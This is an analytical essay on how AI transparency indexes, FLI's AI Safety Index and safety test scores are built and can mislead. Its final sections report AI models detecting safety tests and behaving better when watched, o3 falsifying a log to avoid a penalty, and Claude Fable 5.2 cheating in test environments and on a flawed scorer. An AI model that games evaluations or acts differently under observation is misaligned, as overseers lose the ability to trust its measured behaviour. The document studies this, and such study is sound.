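Three companies had the same model graded in both editions, so their scores give the cleanest comparison. The new method raised the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 50 points, Meta's by 6 and OpenAI's by 1.

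Even so, this is more direct evidence of influence than almost anything in the education record. Companies wrote these reports because the team had asked for them. The AI company Writer, for example, used its report to publish the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model. Companies might have published some of this information anyway, but the timing and form of the disclosure were clearly a response to the index.

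Some of the new points required little disclosure. Companies' average score on data labour, the work of writing and labelling training examples, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers, including Microsoft and Mistral, stated that they had not used outside workers. Without those three, the average was 36%. These averages imply that each of the three earned practically all seven points on the topic. If the statements were accurate, the points were fair under the rules, but each company had disclosed essentially one fact.

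### Why the average fell to 41

Of the 100 questions in the third edition, 55 were new, 36 came from rewording, splitting or merging old ones, and 9 stayed the same. Several became stricter. Developers had previously earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now they had to name the specific capabilities they worked to improve in the later stages of training. Other questions became easier. Developers now had to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and they could earn a point for information they lacked by naming the supplier that held it.

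The change in criteria breaks the series, much like the new French questions on adult learning. The team's announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), reports the fall in the average "with this change in criteria in mind", but its headline omits this caveat.

The effect of the change in companies is easier to remove. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and the 2025 editions.

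| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
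| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Average of the nine | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

The nine companies' average fell by about 6 points, while the overall average fell by 17. The other 11 points came from changes in which companies were included. Five developers that dropped out after 2024, including Microsoft and Stability AI, had averaged 62.6, and their departure lowered the overall average by 2.6 points. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered it by another 8.5. Nearly two-thirds of the overall fall is therefore not evidence that any company disclosed less than before.

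The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. On these figures, they lost 10.8 of the 18 points they had gained.

The remaining 6-point fall was also uneven across companies. Meta and Mistral lost a combined 66 points, while IBM and Writer gained a combined 47. Excluding Meta and Mistral, the average score rose by 1.6 points, although five of the seven remaining companies' scores fell. A modest decline was typical, with a median change of −6 points among all nine companies.

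Part of IBM's gain may come from filling in the form better. In 2025 the team supplied sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied their format in almost all of its own. But IBM also disclosed information that its rivals withheld. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it, and it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million.

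### What the new questions hide

Comparing the same companies across years doesn't correct for changes in the questions. Amazon's loss of 2 points could mean that it disclosed slightly less, or that it disclosed more but faced harder questions. The 6-point average fall could come entirely from stricter questions, or easier questions could have partly offset a larger decline in disclosure. The nine unchanged questions can account for at most nine points of any company's change, far too few to explain the changes in Meta's or Mistral's scores. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 questions would resolve much of this uncertainty.

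Several things changed at once for Mistral. In 2024 it wrote its own report, about a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. In 2025 the team wrote the report, and the model was closed. Mistral's points for data, labour and computing power fell from 15 to 0. About seven of those 15 had come from its statement about outside workers.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) gives another reason not to read this as a simple retreat. The audit scored the documentation of Mistral's 2023 model against 24 of the 2025 questions about training. It earned one point, so Mistral's ordinary documentation had little room to score lower. Either Mistral's points in 2024 came mostly from the report it wrote for the index, or the new questions were much harder.

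The same audit also partly solves the problem of changing questions, because it applied one list of 24 questions to every model. It covered 41 releases from 17 families of downloadable models. Between one release and the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. An unchanged total could hide losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two unusually well-documented models, both scored 17, but the newer one had gained three points and lost three others.

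This is some evidence of a real but small decline. The net loss was ten points over 24 comparisons, or about 0.4 points per comparison on a 24-point scale. If rises and falls were equally likely, 17 changes would split at least as unevenly as 11 to 6 about one time in three. Islam and Zaman scored the documents available in 2026, so developers had had more time to add to the documents for older models. The sample excludes closed models, which include most of the best-known commercial models.

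### What companies stopped disclosing

Some companies disclosed less over time, which is clearer from their individual answers than from their total scores. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, then stopped naming one. Amazon had promised to notify customers about new versions of its models and give them time to switch, but in 2025 it said it published no such policy for its new models.

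Meta still answered, but less completely. It had disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number of chips. It also published no technical report for Llama 4. The trend began earlier. Islam and Zaman found that the first Llama report named each data source and its share of the training data, while later reports gave only broader descriptions or categories.

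These companies disclosed a fact about one model and left it out for the next, though they did not necessarily take old documents offline. Some omissions matter less than others. The rules require an explicit statement even when the answer seems obvious, so OpenAI may have lost a point for not repeating something widely known. Its thinner account of how it enforces its usage rules is a more serious loss. OpenAI had described automated detection, human reviewers, warnings and bans for GPT-4, but the equivalent document for o3, the model graded in 2025, mentioned little more than that the model can refuse to generate some images.

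Disclosures prompted by the index don't always last. AI21 Labs first published the carbon emissions from training its model in its 2024 report, but a year later it omitted them for its new model. Writer, which also first published its emissions in the 2024 edition, continued to earn full marks on computing power and its environmental effects.

### Companies that declined to take part

In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the team contacted sent a report, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official results page, reports this as a drop from 74% to 30%. The longer list of companies may explain some of the drop, but participation also fell among the nine in the table above. All nine wrote a report in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, though Anthropic commented at length on the team's draft.

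In 2024 a company could avoid a score by not submitting a report, as xAI did. In 2025 the team wrote reports for six important companies that had not submitted their own, including xAI, which scored 14. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that still declined and received no score. One company replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another that its team was too busy. A third said this kind of transparency did not suit firms that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

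The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. If the team had scored only volunteers, as it did in 2024, the published average would have fallen from 58 to 54, and the drop would have drawn little attention. The 2025 method gives a fairer picture of the industry, but it makes the 2024 average look too high.

The gap between the two groups has at least two causes. Companies that write their own reports can add facts that no outsider could find. They may also be more open to begin with. On six questions about things that have to be public to count, such as terms of use, they averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5. That difference is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores.

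Companies also had some choice over which model the team graded. In 2024 Microsoft nominated Phi-2, a small model with public weights. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a developer might pick its most transparent model instead of its most important one, and admitted they could not check whether this had happened. There is no evidence that Microsoft chose Phi-2 for that reason.

### Why the largest developers score in the middle

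Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46 in 2025, well below the three leaders and well above the bottom three. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid particularly low ranks but have little reason to lead.

The second half of that explanation fits the evidence better than the first. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and may demand information before it buys. Ordinary users of a chatbot rarely ask where the training data came from. Large developers also believe that disclosure can help their competitors. Google argued that precise figures for computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", and Anthropic said it left 27 of the 100 questions unanswered to protect its competitive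 advantage.

Meta's record makes it harder to believe that companies fear low ranks. It ranked first of ten companies in 2023 and ninth of 13 in 2025. If rank mattered much to Meta, it could probably have regained some points easily, for instance by stating how many chips it had used. The five companies may simply resemble one another, with large policy teams that publish usage rules and valuable technical secrets to protect. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 questions, but a shared business model could explain that even if neither company thought about its rank.

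### Does being named change behaviour?

Two audits of face recognition software offer a better test of this than the index itself. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made many more errors on some demographic groups than on others. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested systems from those three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first audit had cut their error gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as those found in 2017.

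The newly tested companies are a rough control group, which the education benchmarks never had. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the first audit did not cover those two companies, which may have been catching up from an even worse start. But public naming is the most natural explanation for the difference.

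The improvement may have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020), a later study of such audits, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them. Both companies had updated their software after those results were published. Companies may fix the faults an audit tests for and leave similar faults in other tasks. That would still be an improvement, but a smaller one than the published figures suggest.

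The same comparison shows almost no difference for the transparency index. In 2024, companies scored in the first edition averaged only one point more than those scored for the first time. This doesn't prove that the index had no effect, because the newcomers had volunteered and could read the published questions before they answered.

Researchers can also ask the companies. Lauren Kogen, a communication researcher, studied the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which grades technology and telecoms companies on privacy and freedom of expression. She read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies and that campaigners could use such rankings to press for change. The 11 companies were about half of those ranked (Gutermuth, writing about the launch, counted 22, while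 Bommasani and colleagues give 26), and those willing to talk had probably paid the index more attention than the rest. Still, interviews can show why a company changed a policy, which scores alone can't.

### A fourth edition

There was no sign of a 2026 edition by early December 2026, but the previous one had appeared only a year earlier. Wan and colleagues expected the next edition to show more openness about training data, because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of it, with penalties possible from August 2026. They had matched their questions on data to the EU's template for that summary. If scores on those questions rise, the law will be a more likely cause than the index.

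## The AI Safety Index and its changing grades

The transparency index measures how much companies disclose, whereas the AI Safety Index grades their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, publishes it twice a year. A panel of experts gives each company letter grades. No company has yet scored above a C+ overall.

### How the experts grade

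The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. It grades nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies publish, and the rest comes from news reports, safety tests and a survey the institute sends to each company. Reviewers read the evidence and grade each company in each domain, using a written scale. In governance, an A means "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels" and an F means no credible system.

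An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds about a third of a point, and a minus subtracts about a third. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Reviewers decide how much each indicator matters and grade only the domains that fit their expertise. The domains count equally, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

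### Grades over four editions

The 2024 letter grades match those United Nations University reported, and the count of 42 indicators comes from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The other figures come from the Future of Life Institute's own publications, starting with *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
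| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
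| xAI | D− | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Most grades rose between the first two editions, but that is weak evidence of progress, because the institute also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33. Later editions are easier to compare because fewer indicators changed. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) dropped two indicators and added four. The next edition kept all 35 and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The December report gives the July 2025 total as 34 indicators, but the list published that July has 33, which is consistent with the December total of 35.

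Seven companies appear in all three of the latest editions. Their average score rose from 1.40 to 1.64 and then fell to 1.47. Z.ai and DeepSeek, both Chinese, account for two-thirds of the rise.

DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half. The company never answered the survey, and in all three editions the institute told it to publish a safety framework. In December 2025, the institute began giving reviewers a briefing on Chinese law, because Chinese companies face binding rules in areas where American ones mostly make voluntary promises. Two reviewers also joined, one of them Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Better-informed reviewers may have graded Chinese companies more fairly, but that would raise a score without any change in the company's conduct. These changes don't explain why DeepSeek's score then fell, since both Zeng and the briefing remained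 in 2026.

Very small changes in score can also change a company's letter grade. OpenAI went from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though the report's text still lists it as a C+. A single reviewer could cause a larger drop. If three people grade a domain, the minimum in December 2025, and one gives a C instead of a B, the domain score falls by 0.33 points and the overall score by 0.06. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

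Meta's rise of 0.22 points is more convincing, because a stricter panel might explain why most companies' scores fell in July 2026 but not why Meta's rose. xAI's fall of 0.52 points is harder to interpret, because DeepSeek's score fell by about the same amount.

A steady total can also hide changes in individual grades. Anthropic's total barely moved in July 2026, but its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ while its grades in four other domains rose. One of those four was safety frameworks, although a reviewer wrote that Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause development had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

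### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy explains how staff can report danger or wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish their policies in full, as OpenAI had done. A year later, only Anthropic among the four had published one.

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, two months before the first edition of the index, so the policy can't be a response to it. Press pressure is the more likely cause, since Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the policy followed a public row over agreements that seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators.

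Anthropic's policy is a better candidate for a response to the index. In its autumn 2025 survey answers, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, the company wrote that it expected to "share more publicly in the near future". It released a policy that December. Anthropic had announced the plan before the December edition came out, so only the July recommendation could have prompted it.

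But several other pressures date from the same period. In July 2025 AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, launched a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, with more than 35 signatories. AIWI also helped the institute with its research on these policies, so the campaign and the index were not independent. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which protects staff at developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliation and requires a channel for anonymous reports. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, which Anthropic has signed, lists publishing the policy as one example of a healthy risk culture.

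AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first company to publish such a policy "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure". That seems too strong, since SB 53 took effect about two weeks after the article appeared. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published one day after the article, mentions whistleblower protections among the things the law covers. Still, the SB 53 provisions that the institute lists require a reporting channel, not a public policy, so Anthropic may have gone further than it had to. The published policy covers only breaches of the company's own safety framework, and unpublished policies deal with other misconduct.

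Google, Meta and xAI received the same recommendation and faced the same law, but none published a full policy, so neither pressure was enough by itself. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 and may have been more willing to publish one from the start.

Meta's wording suggests that it was responding to SB 53. In 2026, Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. The same phrase appears in SB 53. Lawyers preparing to comply with the law would naturally copy it, while a company responding to the index would have no reason to.

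Companies can also resist public pressure. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

### Answers to the survey

Whether a company answers the survey is the clearest evidence of how it responds to the index, because the survey exists only for the index. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), five of eight in December 2025, and five of nine in July 2026. The institute's press release for the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), presents the five answers as a win for transparency. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new, since OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had already answered in July 2025.

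In December 2025 the institute urged Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete the next survey. Only Meta did. Meta had also reshuffled its leadership, and reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously afterwards, so the recommendation may not have been the main reason it answered. xAI, which had answered both surveys in 2025, did not answer in 2026, and neither did Mistral, which was new to the index.

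Companies have a reason to answer the survey, because doing so can raise their grades. Answering is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers also count as evidence for other indicators. For example, the institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 items and gives a zero wherever it has no information. In 2026 Google had no public policy but scored 5.6 on average, mostly because of its survey answers, while OpenAI scored 5.4 with a published policy.

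Under this method, a company that keeps a good policy secret gets the same score as one that has no policy. A company can improve its score by describing the policy to the institute, which makes the company more open but doesn't make any employee safer. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and must assume their official reports are truthful.

Meta's and xAI's grades changed as one would expect if answering the survey raised a company's grades. Meta's largest gain was in information sharing, where it rose from D− to D+. xAI fell from C to D in information sharing and from D to F in governance. But the institute still used xAI's 2025 answers to score its whistleblowing policy, so the missing survey response probably explains only part of xAI's fall.

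### Frameworks published between editions

In July 2025, the institute told xAI to bring its draft safety framework up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The December 2025 report credits xAI and Meta with publishing formal frameworks. The index may not have prompted them to publish, because both companies had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the index existed. The July 2026 report itself links the latest round of frameworks and updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

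Publishing the frameworks did not immediately raise the companies' grades. Meta and xAI both had a D+ for safety frameworks in July 2025 and again that December. Meta then published a more detailed version and rose to C−, while xAI fell to D. This is some evidence that reviewers judge a framework's contents rather than simply rewarding a company for having one.

Z.ai made the same promise in Seoul. The institute reminded the company in July 2025 to publish its framework, but a year later Z.ai still had not done so.

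### Can expert grades be trusted?

Expert judgment has an advantage over a checklist because reviewers can consider gaps between a company's policies and its behaviour. Meta scored 4.7 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy. At the time, it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches an order not to promote her memoir. Reviewers counted this against Meta when they graded its governance, which a formula based only on the policy could not have done.

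The disadvantage is that the grades depend on who is judging. Only four people served on all three of the latest panels. The institute says it chooses reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and keeps their grades confidential so that they can be candid. It also gives them written scales and keeps the survey questions and indicators largely stable. These are sensible precautions, but grades can still shift if the reviewers or the weights they choose change, even when the indicators stay the same.

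Reviewers who are independent of the companies can also have strong views about them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the last three panels, said in 2025 that humanity would "inevitably lose control" of the superintelligent systems that companies are trying to build. A reviewer who believes this will probably give almost any company building them a low grade for existential safety. That belief may be correct, in which case the low grades are too. The grades can still improve, as OpenAI's did when it rose from F to D+ for existential safety within a year.

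The institute also has a stake in the results. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the July 2025 findings showed that "self-regulation simply isn't working", and called for binding safety standards. Low grades support that argument, but they don't prove bias, since a campaigner might also choose to measure companies because they are doing badly.

One indicator is difficult to defend because companies can earn credit for supporting the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) own campaign. It records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. FLI's December 2025 report describes the statement as "issued by FLI". The definition that reviewers received in 2026 described it as an open letter backed by a broad coalition and left out the institute's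 role.

The indicator has little effect on grades. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators for information sharing equally, raising this one from an F to an A would add less than 0.07 points to a company's overall score. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's has signed, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing. Anthropic got a B+ although none of its leaders had signed. But the indicator measures agreement with a policy rather than openness, and it gives companies an easy reason to dismiss the index as partisan. The institute could drop it with almost no effect on the rest of the index.

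The institute could also test how much the panel affects the scores. Each new panel could regrade some of the evidence from the previous edition without seeing the earlier grades. Any difference in grades would show how much of a company's rise or fall came from the change of reviewers. Publishing the range of grades in each domain, without the reviewers' names, would give readers a rough idea of the uncertainty and still protect the reviewers' candour.

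## Safety test scores for AI models

The AI Safety Index depends on experts' opinions of a company, whereas a safety test measures the company's product. Researchers give an AI model a set of tasks and score how it behaves. The score can be less reliable than it looks, because a developer can train a model for a known test or leave a bad result unpublished. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

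### How answers become a number

On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, launched a Safety Index, unrelated to the Future of Life Institute's. The index scores how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). It covered 56 models at launch.

Five tests go into the score. Four are versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, which checks whether a model keeps refusing when the user tries common tricks to get round its safeguards.

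*FORTRESS* (2025), by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues at the data company Scale, for example, uses 1,010 expert-written prompts designed to get a model to help with threats to national security or public safety. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions that software uses to grade the model's answer. Artificial Analysis reports simpler measures, the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses and the percentage of harmless ones that it answers.

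How a percentage is defined matters as much here as the four-week period did for adult learning. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, another set of published safety tests, gives the chance that a model's safeguards against chemical weapons requests break within one attempt. In November 2026 that was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have a 69% chance of getting through at least once with the Google model and a 25% chance with OpenAI's. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figures would differ, but a low rate per attempt can still mean a much higher chance of success over repeated attempts.

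Artificial Analysis also tests closed and open-weight models differently. It accesses closed models through their developers' services, which may include filters that block dangerous requests, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without such filters. This fairly represents the potential for misuse, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a closed model may score better than an open one because of the filters rather than its training.

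### A model that refuses everything

If a score counted only refusals, a model could get full marks by refusing every request. The invented example below uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. In the last column, refusing a harmful request counts twice as much as answering a harmless one.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score on refusals only | Score with equal weights | Score with refusals counted double |
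|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful model | 95 | 90 | 95 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| Model that refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Useful model, made more cautious | 98 | 85 | 98 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

On refusals alone, the useless model wins. Once harmless requests count too, it falls far behind.

Artificial Analysis uses an average of this kind and gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests, because the harms it covers are so serious. In the last row of the table, the more cautious model refuses three more harmful requests but also five more harmless ones. Its score falls if the two are weighted equally, but rises if refusals of harmful requests count double. This gives a developer who wants a better score a reason to make the model a little too cautious. That may be the right choice for questions about nerve gas, but it is hard to see in a single number.

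The second measure works only if the harmless requests are difficult, since any model will answer a question about the weather. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a better method, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe prompts that look similar. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless but uses a violent word.

### Who chose the harms

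The first version of the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse, and chemical and biological weapons. It leaves out privacy, where the right answer depends on the context, and bias and manipulation, where it is a matter of judgement, so a model with a high score could still flatter or mislead its users.

Industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Nvidia and Microsoft helped develop the list of risks behind the index, and 24 other organisations supported the work. Some of them, including AI21 Labs and the South Korean company NAVER, make models that could be graded on such an index. Scale, whose researchers wrote FORTRESS, is also a partner. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are not listed as partners.

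This arrangement partly resembles the education benchmarks, where ministers chose the goals and the Commission then reported on them. Companies know a lot about how people misuse their products, so it makes sense to ask them, but they also have an interest in starting with the harms their models already handle well. There is no sign that any partner steered the index that way, and weapons and child abuse would be on most people's lists of harms anyway.

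### Picking the best of many results

The best-known evidence that developers adapt to published scores comes from a ranking of general ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The study found that the site let a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

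Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, but their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average. New votes after release would gradually remove this excess, but not any real advantage from choosing the version voters like most, which may not be the most capable.

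The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. In an experiment, training on such data roughly doubled a model's win rate on a test with similar questions. Several of the researchers had a stake in the argument because they worked for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, but the count of private versions doesn't depend on their opinion of the site.

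There is much less evidence about safety tests. No comparable audit seems to show developers testing many versions and publishing the one with the best safety score. The closest parallel is still the face recognition audits, after which companies improved most on the task researchers had publicly tested.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) mentions a routine way developers adapt. When developers catch a model misbehaving in real use, they can turn the case into a test and then work to improve the model's score. This is a sensible way to repair a fault, but it becomes a problem if the model learns to pass the test and still misbehaves in situations the test doesn't cover.

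Some older safety tests have also become too easy to be useful. The Stanford AIMS Lab marks XSTest as saturated, meaning that models score too well on it to be told apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped another safety test, WildGuardTest, from its Decision Index for the same reason. The scores alone can't show whether models have become safer or developers have trained them on the public questions.

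### Results that stay private

A developer can also hide a bad score by not publishing it. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match a published result to a specific model for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

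Only nine of the 31 had a result by launch day, when a business choosing a model would need it most. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for that particular model.

The count covers only published results, and the companies may have tested many of these models privately. It also gives every release equal weight, so if many of the 857 were small variants of the same model, the share for important models could be higher than 3.6%. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so the figure doesn't show whether American companies publish more.

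American developers have been selective too, at least in which tests they report. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety tests published since 2018. Only 12 of them had been used to evaluate leading models as of March 2024. Developers that reported safety results generally used a narrow set of tests, which differed from one developer to another. A company that can choose its tests can leave out the ones it fails, much as Swedish schools left weaker pupils out of PISA.

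Kaiyom and colleagues responded by running the same five tests on 24 models themselves. This makes the scores comparable and prevents developers from choosing the tests. But outsiders can't test models they have no access to, such as those a company uses only internally.

Government testers haven't always been more open. Kaiyom and colleagues note that Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published results for five models without naming them. Anonymous results can show that a problem exists, but they put no pressure on any particular company to fix it.

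### When a model notices the test

An AI model's behaviour during a test can depend on whether it recognises the test, even if the developer neither intended this nor knows about it. By contrast, people who answer a survey about adult learning can't change how many courses they took last month.

A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on its score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs. If it recognised half of the runs as tests and behaved perfectly in those, it misbehaved in 10% of the others, and 10% is the better guide to how it will behave with real users. If it recognised 95% of the runs and behaved perfectly in those, it misbehaved in all the others.

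OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) named test awareness as an issue for the company's fixed safety tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. Small inconsistencies, such as a tool that returns unrealistic data, can reveal the test to the model.

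Training can produce test awareness by accident. OpenAI studied versions of its o3 model from a stage of training that aimed only to make it more capable, before any safety training. In 2% of behaviour tests at the start of the period studied, the model wrote in its reasoning that its behaviour was being tested. By the end, it did so in 20.6%, although the training had included no tests of that kind. It never wrote this during tests of its abilities, so it was not calling everything a test.

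Other developers' models can also recognize safety tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported findings from the lab Neo Research that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months. The Chinese models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

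The safety lab Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test of its behaviour in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the trade news site Forkast. A fall in this figure isn't necessarily good news, because the newer model may have detected just as many tests and mentioned them less often, rather than detecting fewer.

OpenAI had the same difficulty with o3. In one test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of capability training and release, the share of runs in which it falsified the log or otherwise misbehaved fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the rate at which it reasoned about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model might have learned to be honest, or it might have learned not to state its reasons for behaving well, and OpenAI was still working on how to tell which.

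### How awareness changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they notice they are being tested, which would make their safety scores too flattering. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. The models encountered a warning, a restriction or an obstacle while working through long tasks. All six made good decisions less often in the tests than in real use.

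A wrong guess about the purpose of the test may explain this. For example, a model might think the testers want to see whether it can finish the job despite a warning, when they want to see whether it stops. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models only that they were in a test did not significantly change their performance. Telling them the correct purpose raised scores substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered scores. A test designer could therefore raise every model's score just by making the purpose more obvious.

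*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that seems at first to contradict this. The experiment put Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. With an added line stating that the environment was part of a test of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%.

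The two results may be consistent, because that line also hinted at what the test was measuring. peralice called the findings very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the 34% and 7% come from a single environment. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so its low rate on obvious traps may be a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere.

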